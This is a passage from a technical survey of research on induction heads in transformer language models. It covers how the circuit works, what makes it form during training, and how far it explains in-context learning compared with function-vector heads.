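Name-mover heads formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of very different sizes, and beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn the tasks any faster. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often the text requires them, which would explain why models trained on the same text learn them at similar times. But the models also share an architecture and a training procedure, and the researchers didn't vary the data, so the experiment doesn't show that the data determines the timing.

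Later comparisons have varied the random seed, model size and architecture. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared copies of Pythia-14M trained from different random seeds and found that heads attending to the previous token formed at roughly similar checkpoints in all of them. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examined circuits for indirect objects, induction and factual recall in six models with 160 million to 7 billion parameters. A model's architecture predicted the shape of its circuits better than its size did, so a circuit from a small Pythia model may be a better guide to a large Pythia model than to a model of the same size from another family.

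## Induction heads: how the circuit works and what makes it form

An induction circuit continues repeated text. After "A B C A", it predicts B, because B followed A the first time. Language models with at least two layers normally acquire this circuit early in training, whatever their size. Unlike most other mechanisms, it allows two kinds of experiment. Researchers know its parts well enough to hold some fixed during training and watch how the rest develop, and they can also control how repetitive the training text is.

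### The circuit on "A B C A"

The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. The table shows what they do across the sequence, using invented scores. As before, prev(A) means "the token before this one was A".

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Added by the first head | | prev(A) | prev(B) | prev(C) |
| Second head's score, seen from position 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
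| Attention weight | 0.7% | 98% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The first head is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the previous token and adds that token's identity to the residual stream, so the stream at position 2 contains both B and prev(A). The second head, in a later layer, is the induction head. Its query at the last A matches the key prev(A), so it attends almost entirely to position 2. Its output-value part then copies the token at that position, which raises the probability of B.

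*What Survives the Reset* (2026) points out that no part of this circuit depends on what the tokens mean, so it also works on random tokens. But the match must be strong. In a context of 1,000 tokens, a score of 5 would give position 2 only 13% of the attention, and a score of 9.1 would give it 90%.

A single layer can't normally do this. In the first layer, the key at position 2 depends only on the token B and its position, and the query at position 4 depends only on A and its position. Neither encodes that B came after A. A head could attend from the second A to the first, since the tokens match, but it would then copy A instead of B. Theoretical work has found one exception, a single layer whose width grows exponentially.

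The second head has to match by content rather than position, because the earlier occurrence could be anywhere. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) measured how strongly each head's weights depend on the model's encoding of position. In every model, the ten strongest induction heads were among the 30% of heads with the least dependence. Low dependence therefore seems necessary for induction, but many other heads also had it, so it doesn't identify an induction head by itself.

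### Measuring induction

Researchers usually find induction heads with the prefix-matching score. They feed the model n random tokens followed by the same n tokens again, and compute

score = (1/n) · Σ α(i, i − n + 1), summed over i = n + 1 to 2n

Here α(i, j) is the attention a head gives from position i to position j. In "A B C A B C", n is 3, and a perfect induction head attends from positions 4, 5 and 6 to positions 2, 3 and 4. If a head's weights on those positions are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its score is their average, 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over two copies of a 50-token sequence would score about 0.014. The tokens are random so that the model can't predict them from anything it learned about language.

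The score has no natural cut-off, but *What Survives the Reset* counts heads that score above 0.3 as induction heads. The score also measures only where a head attends, and a head could attend to the right token without copying it. Researchers therefore also measure how much the head's output promotes the correct token, and whether the whole model predicts that token. These measures usually improve together, but accuracy tends to improve slightly later because it doesn't change until the correct token overtakes every alternative.

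### Why the change is sudden

Barez and colleagues report that the models Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022 developed induction between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Before that, seeing a pair of tokens once did not help the models when the pair was repeated.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied the cause of such jumps in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, whose label the model had to give. The researchers assigned the labels at random in every sequence, so storing them in the weights did not help. For a long time the model guessed between the two labels it had just seen, with 50% accuracy. Then induction heads formed, and accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%.

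A simplified version of their explanation uses three numbers, a, b and c, whose product should equal 1. With a loss of ½(1 − abc)², gradient descent changes a at a rate of bc(1 − abc). If all three start at 0.1, the initial rate is only about 0.01, because each number has little effect while the other two are small. The product takes about 8.1 units of time to rise from 0.001 to 0.125, then only another 1.4 to reach 0.73. If b and c are already 1, a grows smoothly from the start and the product reaches 0.73 after 1.2 units. So several parts can produce a sudden change when they develop together, even if each would develop smoothly with the others already in place.

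Singh and colleagues looked for such parts in the transformer using a method they call clamping. They set chosen activations to the values a finished circuit would produce, kept them there throughout training, and let the model learn the rest. For simplicity, they used only one head in the second layer.

| Clamped part | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| None | A long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
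| Where the previous-token head attends | A similar curve |
| The whole previous-token step | A much sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token step and copying | A nearly smooth decline |
| The previous-token step and matching | A smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues concluded that the sudden change comes mainly from the interaction of three subcircuits: the previous-token step, query-key matching, and label copying. Earlier accounts had concentrated on the first two and treated copying as easy. Saved checkpoints could have shown the order in which these parts develop, but clamping also tests whether one part delays the others.

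The subcircuits also respond to different properties of the data. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of different characters, the model learned to match more slowly, but copying was unaffected. Increasing the number of labels slowed only copying. Either change delayed the induction heads, so the researchers could not have identified the slower subcircuit from the total delay alone. They suggest that a larger vocabulary may delay induction in language models by making copying harder, but they didn't test this on text.

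With all eight second-layer heads available, the model formed more induction heads than it needed. Its strongest head alone could solve the task with about 98% accuracy, and so could the other seven together. Removing any one of the weaker heads made almost no difference. Each of the eight could also learn the task when it was the only second-layer head throughout training, but more slowly than the full set, so the extra heads helped the model learn faster.

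### A theory with three parameters

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues analysed a similar task mathematically. The model receives N pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items, and must output that item's label. Their transformer has two layers with one head each, and it keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding it to the residual stream. If the items and labels are vectors of length D, the model has 28D² weights, or 114,688 for D = 64.

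They proved that if all weights start at zero, training moves these weights only within a 19-dimensional space, whatever the values of D and N. The proof relies on symmetry. The items and labels are random vectors with no preferred direction, so rotating all the items, for example, leaves the training problem unchanged. The average gradient must also stay the same under rotation, which leaves only one or two adjustable numbers in each block of a weight matrix.

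In their experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β makes the final item attend to the label that follows its earlier occurrence.
- γ makes the model output the label that the second head retrieves.

These correspond closely to the three subcircuits that Singh and colleagues found by clamping. When Muşat and colleagues let only these three numbers change, the induction head formed at least as fast as before.

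Under a few more assumptions, γ provably grows first, then β, and finally α. Before training, attention spreads evenly over the context, so the second head returns an average of all the items and labels. The correct label contributes a small part of this average, proportional to 1/N, which is enough for γ to start growing. The gradient for β also depends on the weak signal from the untrained first layer, so it is proportional to 1/N². Once β and γ are large, α has a strong gradient and grows quickly. The total waiting time is proportional to N², so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it.

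The order may be different in language models. Ge and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B acquired previous-token features before features for continuing repeated sequences, whereas in this theory the previous-token step comes last. Ordinary text probably gives a model other reasons to record the previous token, such as recognising a word split into two tokens. In the theory's task, that information has no other use. The proof of the waiting time also assumes that items and labels never overlap in direction and that the question always concerns the last pair.

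Starting from zero also removes the influence of the random initial weights. In a transformer with three layers and one head per layer, the two steps of induction could use layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained such models on the same task and found that the initial weights affected which pair formed the circuit. So the data can favour an induction circuit without determining which heads will form it.

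### Predicting when the heads appear

A model can change suddenly without a sudden change in its training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the examples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly throughout training. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider looked for a formula to predict when induction heads form.

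They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size B, which is the number of sequences in each update of the weights, and the context length C, which is the number of tokens in each sequence. For each model, they took the point where the best prefix-matching score first turned upwards. They then added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and fitted all 35 results with

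U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where U is the number of updates before induction heads begin to appear. With B = 16 and C = 1,024, this gives about 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16 × 1,024 tokens, so the heads should appear after about 46 million tokens. The next table compares the formula with averages over three training runs for each of six configurations:

| Batch size | Context length | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Predicted tokens |
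|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 16 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 46 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 60 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 170 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 410 million |

Doubling the batch size is predicted to make induction heads form in 23% fewer updates but after 55% more tokens. Forming them in fewer updates doesn't guarantee a better model. With a context length of 1,024 and training fixed at one billion tokens, the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64. Larger batches produced induction heads in fewer updates but ended with a higher loss.

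Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both counts include the number of tokens per update, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. A fairer test is to fit the formula to 28 of the models and predict the other seven. In five such tests, it explained 77% to 93% of the variation.

Model size had no detectable effect on the number of updates needed, but the estimate is uncertain enough that a tenfold larger model could need about a quarter fewer or a third more. All six Pythia models used the same batch size and context length, so the formula has support from only one training configuration for models above 350 million parameters. The formula also has no term for learning rate, which the team kept the same for all the models it trained.

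The formula also has no term for the training text. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared three models of about a billion parameters. The induction circuit reached its final size after about 6 billion tokens in the model trained on the Pile, and after 20 to 23 billion in two models trained on DCLM, a collection of web pages. For Pythia's settings, the formula predicts that heads begin to appear after about 820 million tokens. This is consistent with the measurements, since a circuit can start forming long before it reaches its final size. But the difference between datasets suggests that a rule for the whole process would need to account for the data, although the models also differ in architecture.

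Aoyama and colleagues attribute the formula's apparent conflict with the theory of Muşat and colleagues, in which longer contexts delay induction, to the competing effects of a longer context. It provides more tokens per update and more repeated word pairs, which both help, but it also makes the right token harder to find. The theory isolates this last effect because each of its sequences contains exactly one question. In ordinary text, the benefits seem to outweigh the added difficulty up to a point. The formula's largest error in the table is at the longest context, where the heads appeared later than predicted. This is consistent with the benefits levelling off, but Aoyama and colleagues haven't established the cause.

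### How repetitive the text has to be

Longer passages contain more repetition, so Aoyama and colleagues also varied repetition on its own. They kept the context at 64 tokens and selected real passages so that between 30% and 100% of them contained a repeated word pair. At 30%, no induction heads formed. Above that, more repetition made the heads strengthen faster but had no clear effect on when they first appeared. The comparison included only seven settings, so it could have missed a moderate effect on timing.

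A more precise experiment used two measures of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence "red fox and the grey owl red fox grey owl", four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. "Red" is followed by "fox" again and "grey" by "owl", but the second "fox" is followed by a different token and the second "owl" by nothing, so the reliability is 2/4, or 0.5.

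The researchers generated artificial text using the word-pair statistics of real web text, imposed a chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each sequence, and trained 60 models on different combinations. Strong induction heads formed only above a fairly clear boundary:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

The best head has a fitted score of 0.5 along this line. The required reliability falls from about 0.89 when 1% of tokens are repeats to 0.37 when 10% are and 0.20 when half are.

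Reliability matters more than frequency. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 produced induction heads, but text with the two values swapped didn't, even though both contain the same number of repeated pairs. This makes sense, because in the second text a head that always copied the earlier successor would be wrong nine times out of ten.

The boundary doesn't transfer directly to natural text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, 1,024-token passages have an average frequency of 0.46 and a reliability of 0.14. The formula would require a reliability of 0.21, yet induction heads formed in models trained on this text. One likely reason is that every word in the artificial text has the same reliability. In real text, names and words split into several tokens probably repeat far more reliably than average, so a head can reduce the loss by copying them.

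In a final experiment, the team generated text from invented rules and found that repetition wasn't always enough to produce induction heads. When repetition was very frequent and reliable, induction heads formed as long as each word's identity affected which word came next. Near the boundary, they formed only if the text also had groups of words with similar successors and, like real languages, a few very common words and many rare ones. Models trained on texts in which words had no influence on their successors never developed high prefix-matching scores, but some still learned to copy, perhaps through a mechanism the score doesn't detect.

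These experiments change the data but not the architecture, so they are good evidence that reliable repetition causes induction heads to form. Conversely, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) suppressed induction by arranging the training so that copying could not predict the correct next token.

### Giving the model a copying module

The architecture also affects how many induction heads form. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a copying module next to the unembedding matrix. At each step, the module compares the current position with every earlier one, much as an attention head does, and turns the resulting weights directly into probabilities for the tokens at those positions. The model's prediction is a mixture:

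p(token) = (1 − g) · p_vocabulary(token) + g · p_copy(token)

The model computes g at each step, so it can set g near 0 when copying wouldn't help. If g is 0.4 and B has a probability of 0.1 from the vocabulary and 0.9 from the module, its final probability is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42. Nothing in the training marks which tokens to copy, but the model has many chances to learn this, since about 60% of the tokens in the training text had already occurred in the same 4,000-token context.

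On a short test with random tokens, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with this module had 4 induction heads outside the module, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models trained on the same data. Models with the module and access to the whole context predicted repeated random sequences almost perfectly at every length tested, while ordinary models got worse as the distance to the earlier copy increased.

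The module seems to take over work that ordinary models spread across many heads. It probably replaces only the second half of the circuit. To point from the last A to B, it still relies on earlier layers to record in the representation at B that A came before. The count also depends on the cut-off of 0.3, so weaker heads may contribute too. Even so, the same text produced noticeably different internal mechanisms once the model had another way to copy to the output.

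### Heads that copy words and meanings

An ordinary induction head copies one token at a time, but many words span several tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that seem to copy whole words, which they called concept induction heads. For example, a tokeniser may split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the model is about to repeat the word, a token induction head attends to the next piece, while a concept induction head attends to the end of the word, where models tend to collect its meaning.

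To find concept heads, the researchers took a head's output from a prompt containing an earlier "waxwing" and patched it into a prompt without that earlier occurrence, at the position just before the word. They measured whether the word's second piece became more probable one step later. A head that raises the probability of a piece that far ahead may be carrying the whole word. To find token heads, they used random tokens and measured the effect on the next token. In four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, the rankings of concept heads and token heads had little overlap.

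Ablation separated the two types of head further. In Llama-2-7B, removing the concept heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Removing the token heads had the reverse effect. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, because either type of head is enough for that task. With its 32 strongest token heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat. After the same ablation, Llama-3-8B was asked to copy a short Python loop and wrote different code that does the same thing. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

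The concept heads appear to carry meaning independently of language. The researchers recorded these heads' outputs while Llama-2-7B translated a word from Spanish to Italian, then patched them into the model as it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then often gave the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. Checkpoints from OLMo-2-7B suggest that some concept heads begin as token heads and change later in training, but the pattern was weaker in Pythia.

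Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe a more abstract variant in Llama-3-70B. Their prompts follow a rule such as ABA, in which the third token repeats the first. After "dog cup dog" and "sun key sun", the model should continue "pen map" with "pen". An ordinary induction head can't help, because neither "pen" nor "map" has occurred before. The model solved 95% of such problems, using random tokens, and the researchers identified three steps:

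1. Symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within each example and record the role of the last one, such as "same as the first".
2. Symbolic induction heads use the roles from earlier examples to predict the role of the missing token.
3. Retrieval heads find the token with that role in the unfinished example and output it.

The key test used pairs of prompts in which the same token had different roles. Patching the outputs of the first two types of head between the prompts shifted the model's answer towards the token that the other rule required. Ablating the highest-ranked heads of any of the three types quickly destroyed the ability. The outputs of the first two types still contain some information about the particular tokens, so the roles are only approximately abstract.

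Despite their name, a standard induction test would miss most symbolic induction heads. Across all the heads in the model, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of only 0.13 with the prefix-matching score, but 0.82 with a measure of function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task shown by the examples in a prompt. A model can learn a rule from its prompt using heads that score poorly on repeated random text, which is relevant to the dispute over whether ordinary induction heads explain in-context learning.

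## Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

Language models can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which seems much more general than copying. Yet *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads, or heads that work similarly, provide most of the in-context learning in transformers of every size. Researchers have since tested this hypothesis by removing these heads, changing the training data and measuring in-context learning in a second way. It has held up well on the original measure but poorly on the second.

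### The original argument

Olsson and colleagues worked with 34 models, the largest of which had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. All of these models are weak by current standards. The argument has six premises:

1. Induction heads form in the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning improves sharply.
2. If a change to the architecture makes induction easier, the improvement comes earlier, or appears in models that otherwise lack it.
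3. Removing induction heads from small models removes much of their in-context learning.
4. In a large model, some of the heads that copy random text also translate and match abstract patterns.
5. The copying mechanism could do such things if it compared meanings instead of exact tokens.
6. Small and large models look alike in every measurement the team made on both.

The conclusion is that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning in models of every size. It doesn't follow strictly from the premises. Olsson and colleagues offer it as the simplest explanation of all six and call their evidence preliminary and indirect. Only two of the premises rest on interventions, and both of those experiments used small models:

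| Premise | Type of evidence | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared timing | Correlation | All sizes |
| 2. Easier induction | Causal, through the architecture | One and two layers |
| 3. Ablation | Causal, through the heads | One to six layers |
| 4. Abstract behaviour | Individual examples | 40 layers |
| 5. Flexible mechanism | Analysis of the weights, then extrapolation | Two layers, attention only |
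| 6. Continuity | Analogy | From small to large |

In this argument, "in-context learning" means the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

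The models' predictions also changed as one would expect from copying. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "Dursleys", which had occurred before, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

This is still only a correlation, and it could mislead. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may be learning to combine heads across layers in general during this window, and that induction may be only one of several abilities that result. They also had at most 15 checkpoints for each of the large models, so the shared timing is weaker evidence for those models.

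### The smeared-key experiment and the ablations

The second premise comes from a small change to the architecture that removes the usual need for two layers. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. In the sequence "A B C A", a head with s = 0 gives the position of B the key of the first A. The last A can then match that position and copy B within one layer.

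With these "smeared keys", one-layer models developed the in-context learning they otherwise never acquire, and two-layer models developed it earlier. As Barez and colleagues point out, ablating a finished model can't provide this kind of evidence. The result also weakens the alternative explanation for small models, because heads in a one-layer model have no other layer to combine with. In larger models, other combinations of heads could still contribute. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction is the minimal mechanism for a large improvement.

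The ablations support the third premise most clearly in models without MLPs, where nearly all the token-loss difference came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, the evidence is only suggestive, because some in-context learning may come from interactions between heads and MLPs. The ablations did not include the full-scale models, partly because of the cost.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the mechanism more closely in two-layer models by replacing each head's attention pattern with an idealised one. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, or about 75% when it also matched pairs of tokens. The textbook description leaves about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained, even in these tiny models.

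Later work found similar effects in larger models on a task well suited to copying. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance once all their induction heads were removed. A 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

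For more abstract tasks, Olsson and colleagues had only examples of individual heads. One head in the 40-layer model helped to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word whose translation should come next. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the line combines a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. Both heads passed the usual test for induction heads on repeated random text. These examples show that an induction head can do more than copy, but they don't show how much in-context learning such heads account for.

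### Two measures with one name

Most researchers instead use "in-context learning" to mean the ability to learn a task from a few examples. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". Researchers measure this few-shot ability by the share of correct answers. Olsson and colleagues discuss both meanings and choose the token-loss difference because it doesn't depend on a particular selection of tasks.

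A model can easily do well on one measure and poorly on the other. A model that could only copy would predict the later parts of a repetitive text well, but it would never answer "Cairo", since that word isn't in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues also found about the same token-loss difference in a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, although the larger one presumably learns many more tasks from examples. The larger models gained most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, before the token-loss measure begins.

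A high token-loss difference can even be a sign of poor prediction. Ablating most of the other heads in the small attention-only models raised the difference, probably because copying helps more when a model is worse at ordinary prediction. More recently, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary model with a "looped" one, which runs some of its layers twice. The looped model's loss fell more between the 50th and 500th tokens but remained higher than the ordinary model's.

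### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with a rival explanation of few-shot learning: function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task in the prompt. To find such heads, researchers first record a head's average output on intact prompts for a task. They then shuffle the answers, as in "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:", and replace the head's output with that average. For a head a and a correct answer y,

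score(a) = p(y, with the output of a replaced) − p(y, without the replacement)

where both probabilities come from the shuffled prompt. If the replacement raises the probability of "Cairo" from 10% to 25%, the score is 0.15. The final score is an average over many prompts and tasks.

A function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the strongest heads. In most of Yin and Steinhardt's models, adding this vector to the residual stream on shuffled prompts restored most of the lost accuracy, so the vector carries usable information about the task. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) describes a variant that takes the vector from a single prompt and adds it to a prompt with no examples.

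Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found that induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly distinct. In seven models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had none in common, and in the others they overlapped by only 5% to 15%. But a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads. Because of this correlation, ablating the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that encode the task.

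To separate the two, the researchers removed between 1% and 20% of the heads of one type but spared the top 2% of the other type. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, whereas removing function-vector heads reduced it severely. The gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either type had similar effects before the researchers controlled for the overlap.

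The token-loss difference showed the opposite pattern. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered it more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. How much these heads matter therefore depends heavily on which measure of in-context learning is used.

Kapl and colleagues found the same division in three newer models based on a 3-billion-parameter design, but the balance between the two types of head varied. They trained an ordinary model, a looped model, and one that started with four layers and grew by copying blocks of layers. At higher ablation levels, removing induction heads damaged the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one, on both measures. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads were copies of two early ones. All three models saw the same 100 billion tokens in the same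 order, so the architecture and the way the model grew must have caused this difference.

### Training without a reward for copying

Ablations show what a trained model uses, but a model might still need induction heads during training to learn the other mechanisms. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* tests this with a training method called HAPAX. When a pair of adjacent tokens repeats in the context, HAPAX ignores the loss on the second token of the repeat. In "red fox and red fox", for example, the model still reads the second "fox" but isn't trained to predict it.

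The researchers trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile. HAPAX ignored the loss on 31.7% of those tokens. The few-shot tests used 34 tasks that normally require an answer that isn't in the prompt. Some of these tasks have so few possible answers that the correct one can appear among the examples by chance, so the researchers also ran a version that prevented this.

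| | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads whose prefix-matching score ever exceeded 0.8 | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Few-shot accuracy, ordinary prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Few-shot accuracy, answer excluded from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A third model ignored the same number of tokens as HAPAX, but chosen at random. It repeated random text with 93.5% accuracy, almost as well as the ordinary model, so HAPAX copied less well because of which tokens it ignored, not how many. The HAPAX model acquired few-shot ability at about the same point in training as the ordinary model, but without the sudden formation of induction heads. It still developed function-vector heads, and its few-shot performance still depended on them.

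A tendency to copy answers from the examples can only hurt when the correct answer is never among them, so the last row of the table doesn't mean that HAPAX makes a model better at abstract tasks. On three tasks that require classifying or otherwise judging whole sentences, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7% when the researchers excluded the correct answer from the examples, while the HAPAX model's rose from 9.4% to 18.1%. Copying is also very useful for ordinary prediction. At step 5,000, the HAPAX model's loss on unseen text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model, so it typically gave the correct token about a third as much probability.

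HAPAX removes practice at copying and also discourages it. The model gets feedback only where the pair of tokens is new, and copying an earlier successor there is always wrong. The model can therefore learn to avoid copying, which probably explains why its accuracy on repeated natural text fell during training. Of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. The experiment is more striking because few-shot ability developed even though training discouraged copying.

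The researchers also recalculated the token-loss difference using only tokens that a model can't predict by copying. The ordinary model's sudden rise disappeared, and the HAPAX model did at least as well. This is good evidence that the jump Olsson and colleagues observed comes mostly from predicting repeated text.

However, copying can be inexact, so a stricter version of HAPAX also ignored tokens that resembled earlier ones, such as "National" with and without a space before it. This left out 52.5% of the text. The stricter version lowered few-shot accuracy on ordinary prompts, but when the answer was excluded from the prompt, it still beat ordinary training on 16 of the 26 tasks where results clearly differed. On tasks whose answer was in the prompt, both versions did worse than ordinary training in nearly every case where results clearly differed. All the models had low accuracy on many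 of the abstract tasks (4% to 6% for translation), so the results may not extend to harder tasks or more capable models. A comparison of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

### Adding practice at copying

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, strengthening them should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by adding artificial snippets to the training text, each with 20 random tokens followed by the same 20. Snippets preceded half of the natural texts at the start of training, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. The researchers call the method Bi-Induct because they also tried snippets that repeat the tokens in reverse. They kept the amount of computation equal and trained models of three sizes, with three runs of each.

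The snippets had almost no effect on standard few-shot benchmarks. On a second set of 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, results were similar at the two smaller model sizes, but the largest model did clearly better when trained on natural text alone. The next table compares models trained on natural text with those also trained on repeated snippets. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The last two columns give the relative change in accuracy on the simple tasks after the researchers removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, or the same number of random heads.

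| Parameters | Training text | Perplexity | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | Natural | 21.8 | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 0.13 billion | With snippets | 25.8 | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | Natural | 16.0 | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 0.5 billion | With snippets | 17.9 | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | Natural | 14.1 | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| 1 billion | With snippets | 14.9 | −14.5% | −2.6% |

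Models trained on natural text depended more on their induction heads. Sabry and Belz conclude that training can make a mechanism stronger without making the model rely on it, perhaps because the snippets create several heads that can replace one another. The 17% improvement from removing random heads suggests that the measurements for the smallest model are noisy.

The results for the largest model are weaker evidence against induction heads than they first appear. At the two smaller sizes, the snippets produced slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had stronger early peaks, more induction heads and better few-shot results. The snippets also replaced some natural text, which alone could have made the model worse. The experiment shows that training on copying is a poor way to improve few-shot learning, but it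 can't show that stronger induction heads would be useless.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports a seemingly opposite result. The researchers estimated which training texts most influenced the induction heads of Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then retrained the models through the period when the heads form, either repeating the most influential texts or ignoring their gradients. Repeating the texts strengthened the heads and improved in-context learning, while ignoring their gradients weakened both. The researchers describe this as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning.

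Their measure of in-context learning, however, was a version of the token-loss difference, which compared the loss on the 500th token with the average over the first 50. The most influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code, so the models may have learned other ways of copying from them too. The experiment shows that these texts affect both the heads and the measure. It is weaker evidence that the heads cause the change in the measure, and it doesn't test few-shot learning.

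### Where the results still conflict

Grouping the results by measure resolves most of the disagreement, but two conflicts remain. When in-context learning is measured by the token-loss difference, the ablations in larger models and the changes to the training data both support Olsson and colleagues' claim. The negative results concern few-shot tasks, especially those whose answer isn't in the prompt.

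Studies disagree about how much induction heads matter for few-shot tasks. Sabry and Belz found that removing them lowered accuracy by 15% to 23% in models trained on natural text, and they cite an ablation study by Crosbie and Shutova with drops of up to 32% on abstract patterns. Yin and Steinhardt found almost no effect in large models. The likely reason for the difference is the overlap between induction heads and function vector heads. Sabry and Belz chose heads by their induction scores alone, and Yin and Steinhardt also saw a clear drop when they chose heads that way. Copying should also help with some of the simple tasks, because the answer is in the prompt.

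The other conflict concerns the smallest models, where Yin and Steinhardt found that removing either type of head had no clear effect on their token-loss difference, whereas Olsson and colleagues found a large effect. The control for overlap may be a problem here. Pythia-70M has only 48 heads, so the top 2% is a single head, and excluding it from removal may have left the most important induction head in place.

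Induction heads therefore explain only part of in-context learning. They cause most of the sudden improvement in predicting repeated text, and in small models without MLPs they account for nearly all of the token-loss difference. They probably also help with few-shot tasks whose answer is in the prompt. But they are not the main mechanism by which larger models learn a task from examples, such as naming capitals.

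Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random text, and their evidence from timing and ablation concerns the heads that pass this test. Their hypothesis was broader and included heads that match similar meanings instead of identical tokens. The concept and symbolic induction heads in later models fit that description, and some function-vector heads might too, but most symbolic induction heads would fail the repeated-text test. The broader hypothesis may be true, but it needs separate evidence.

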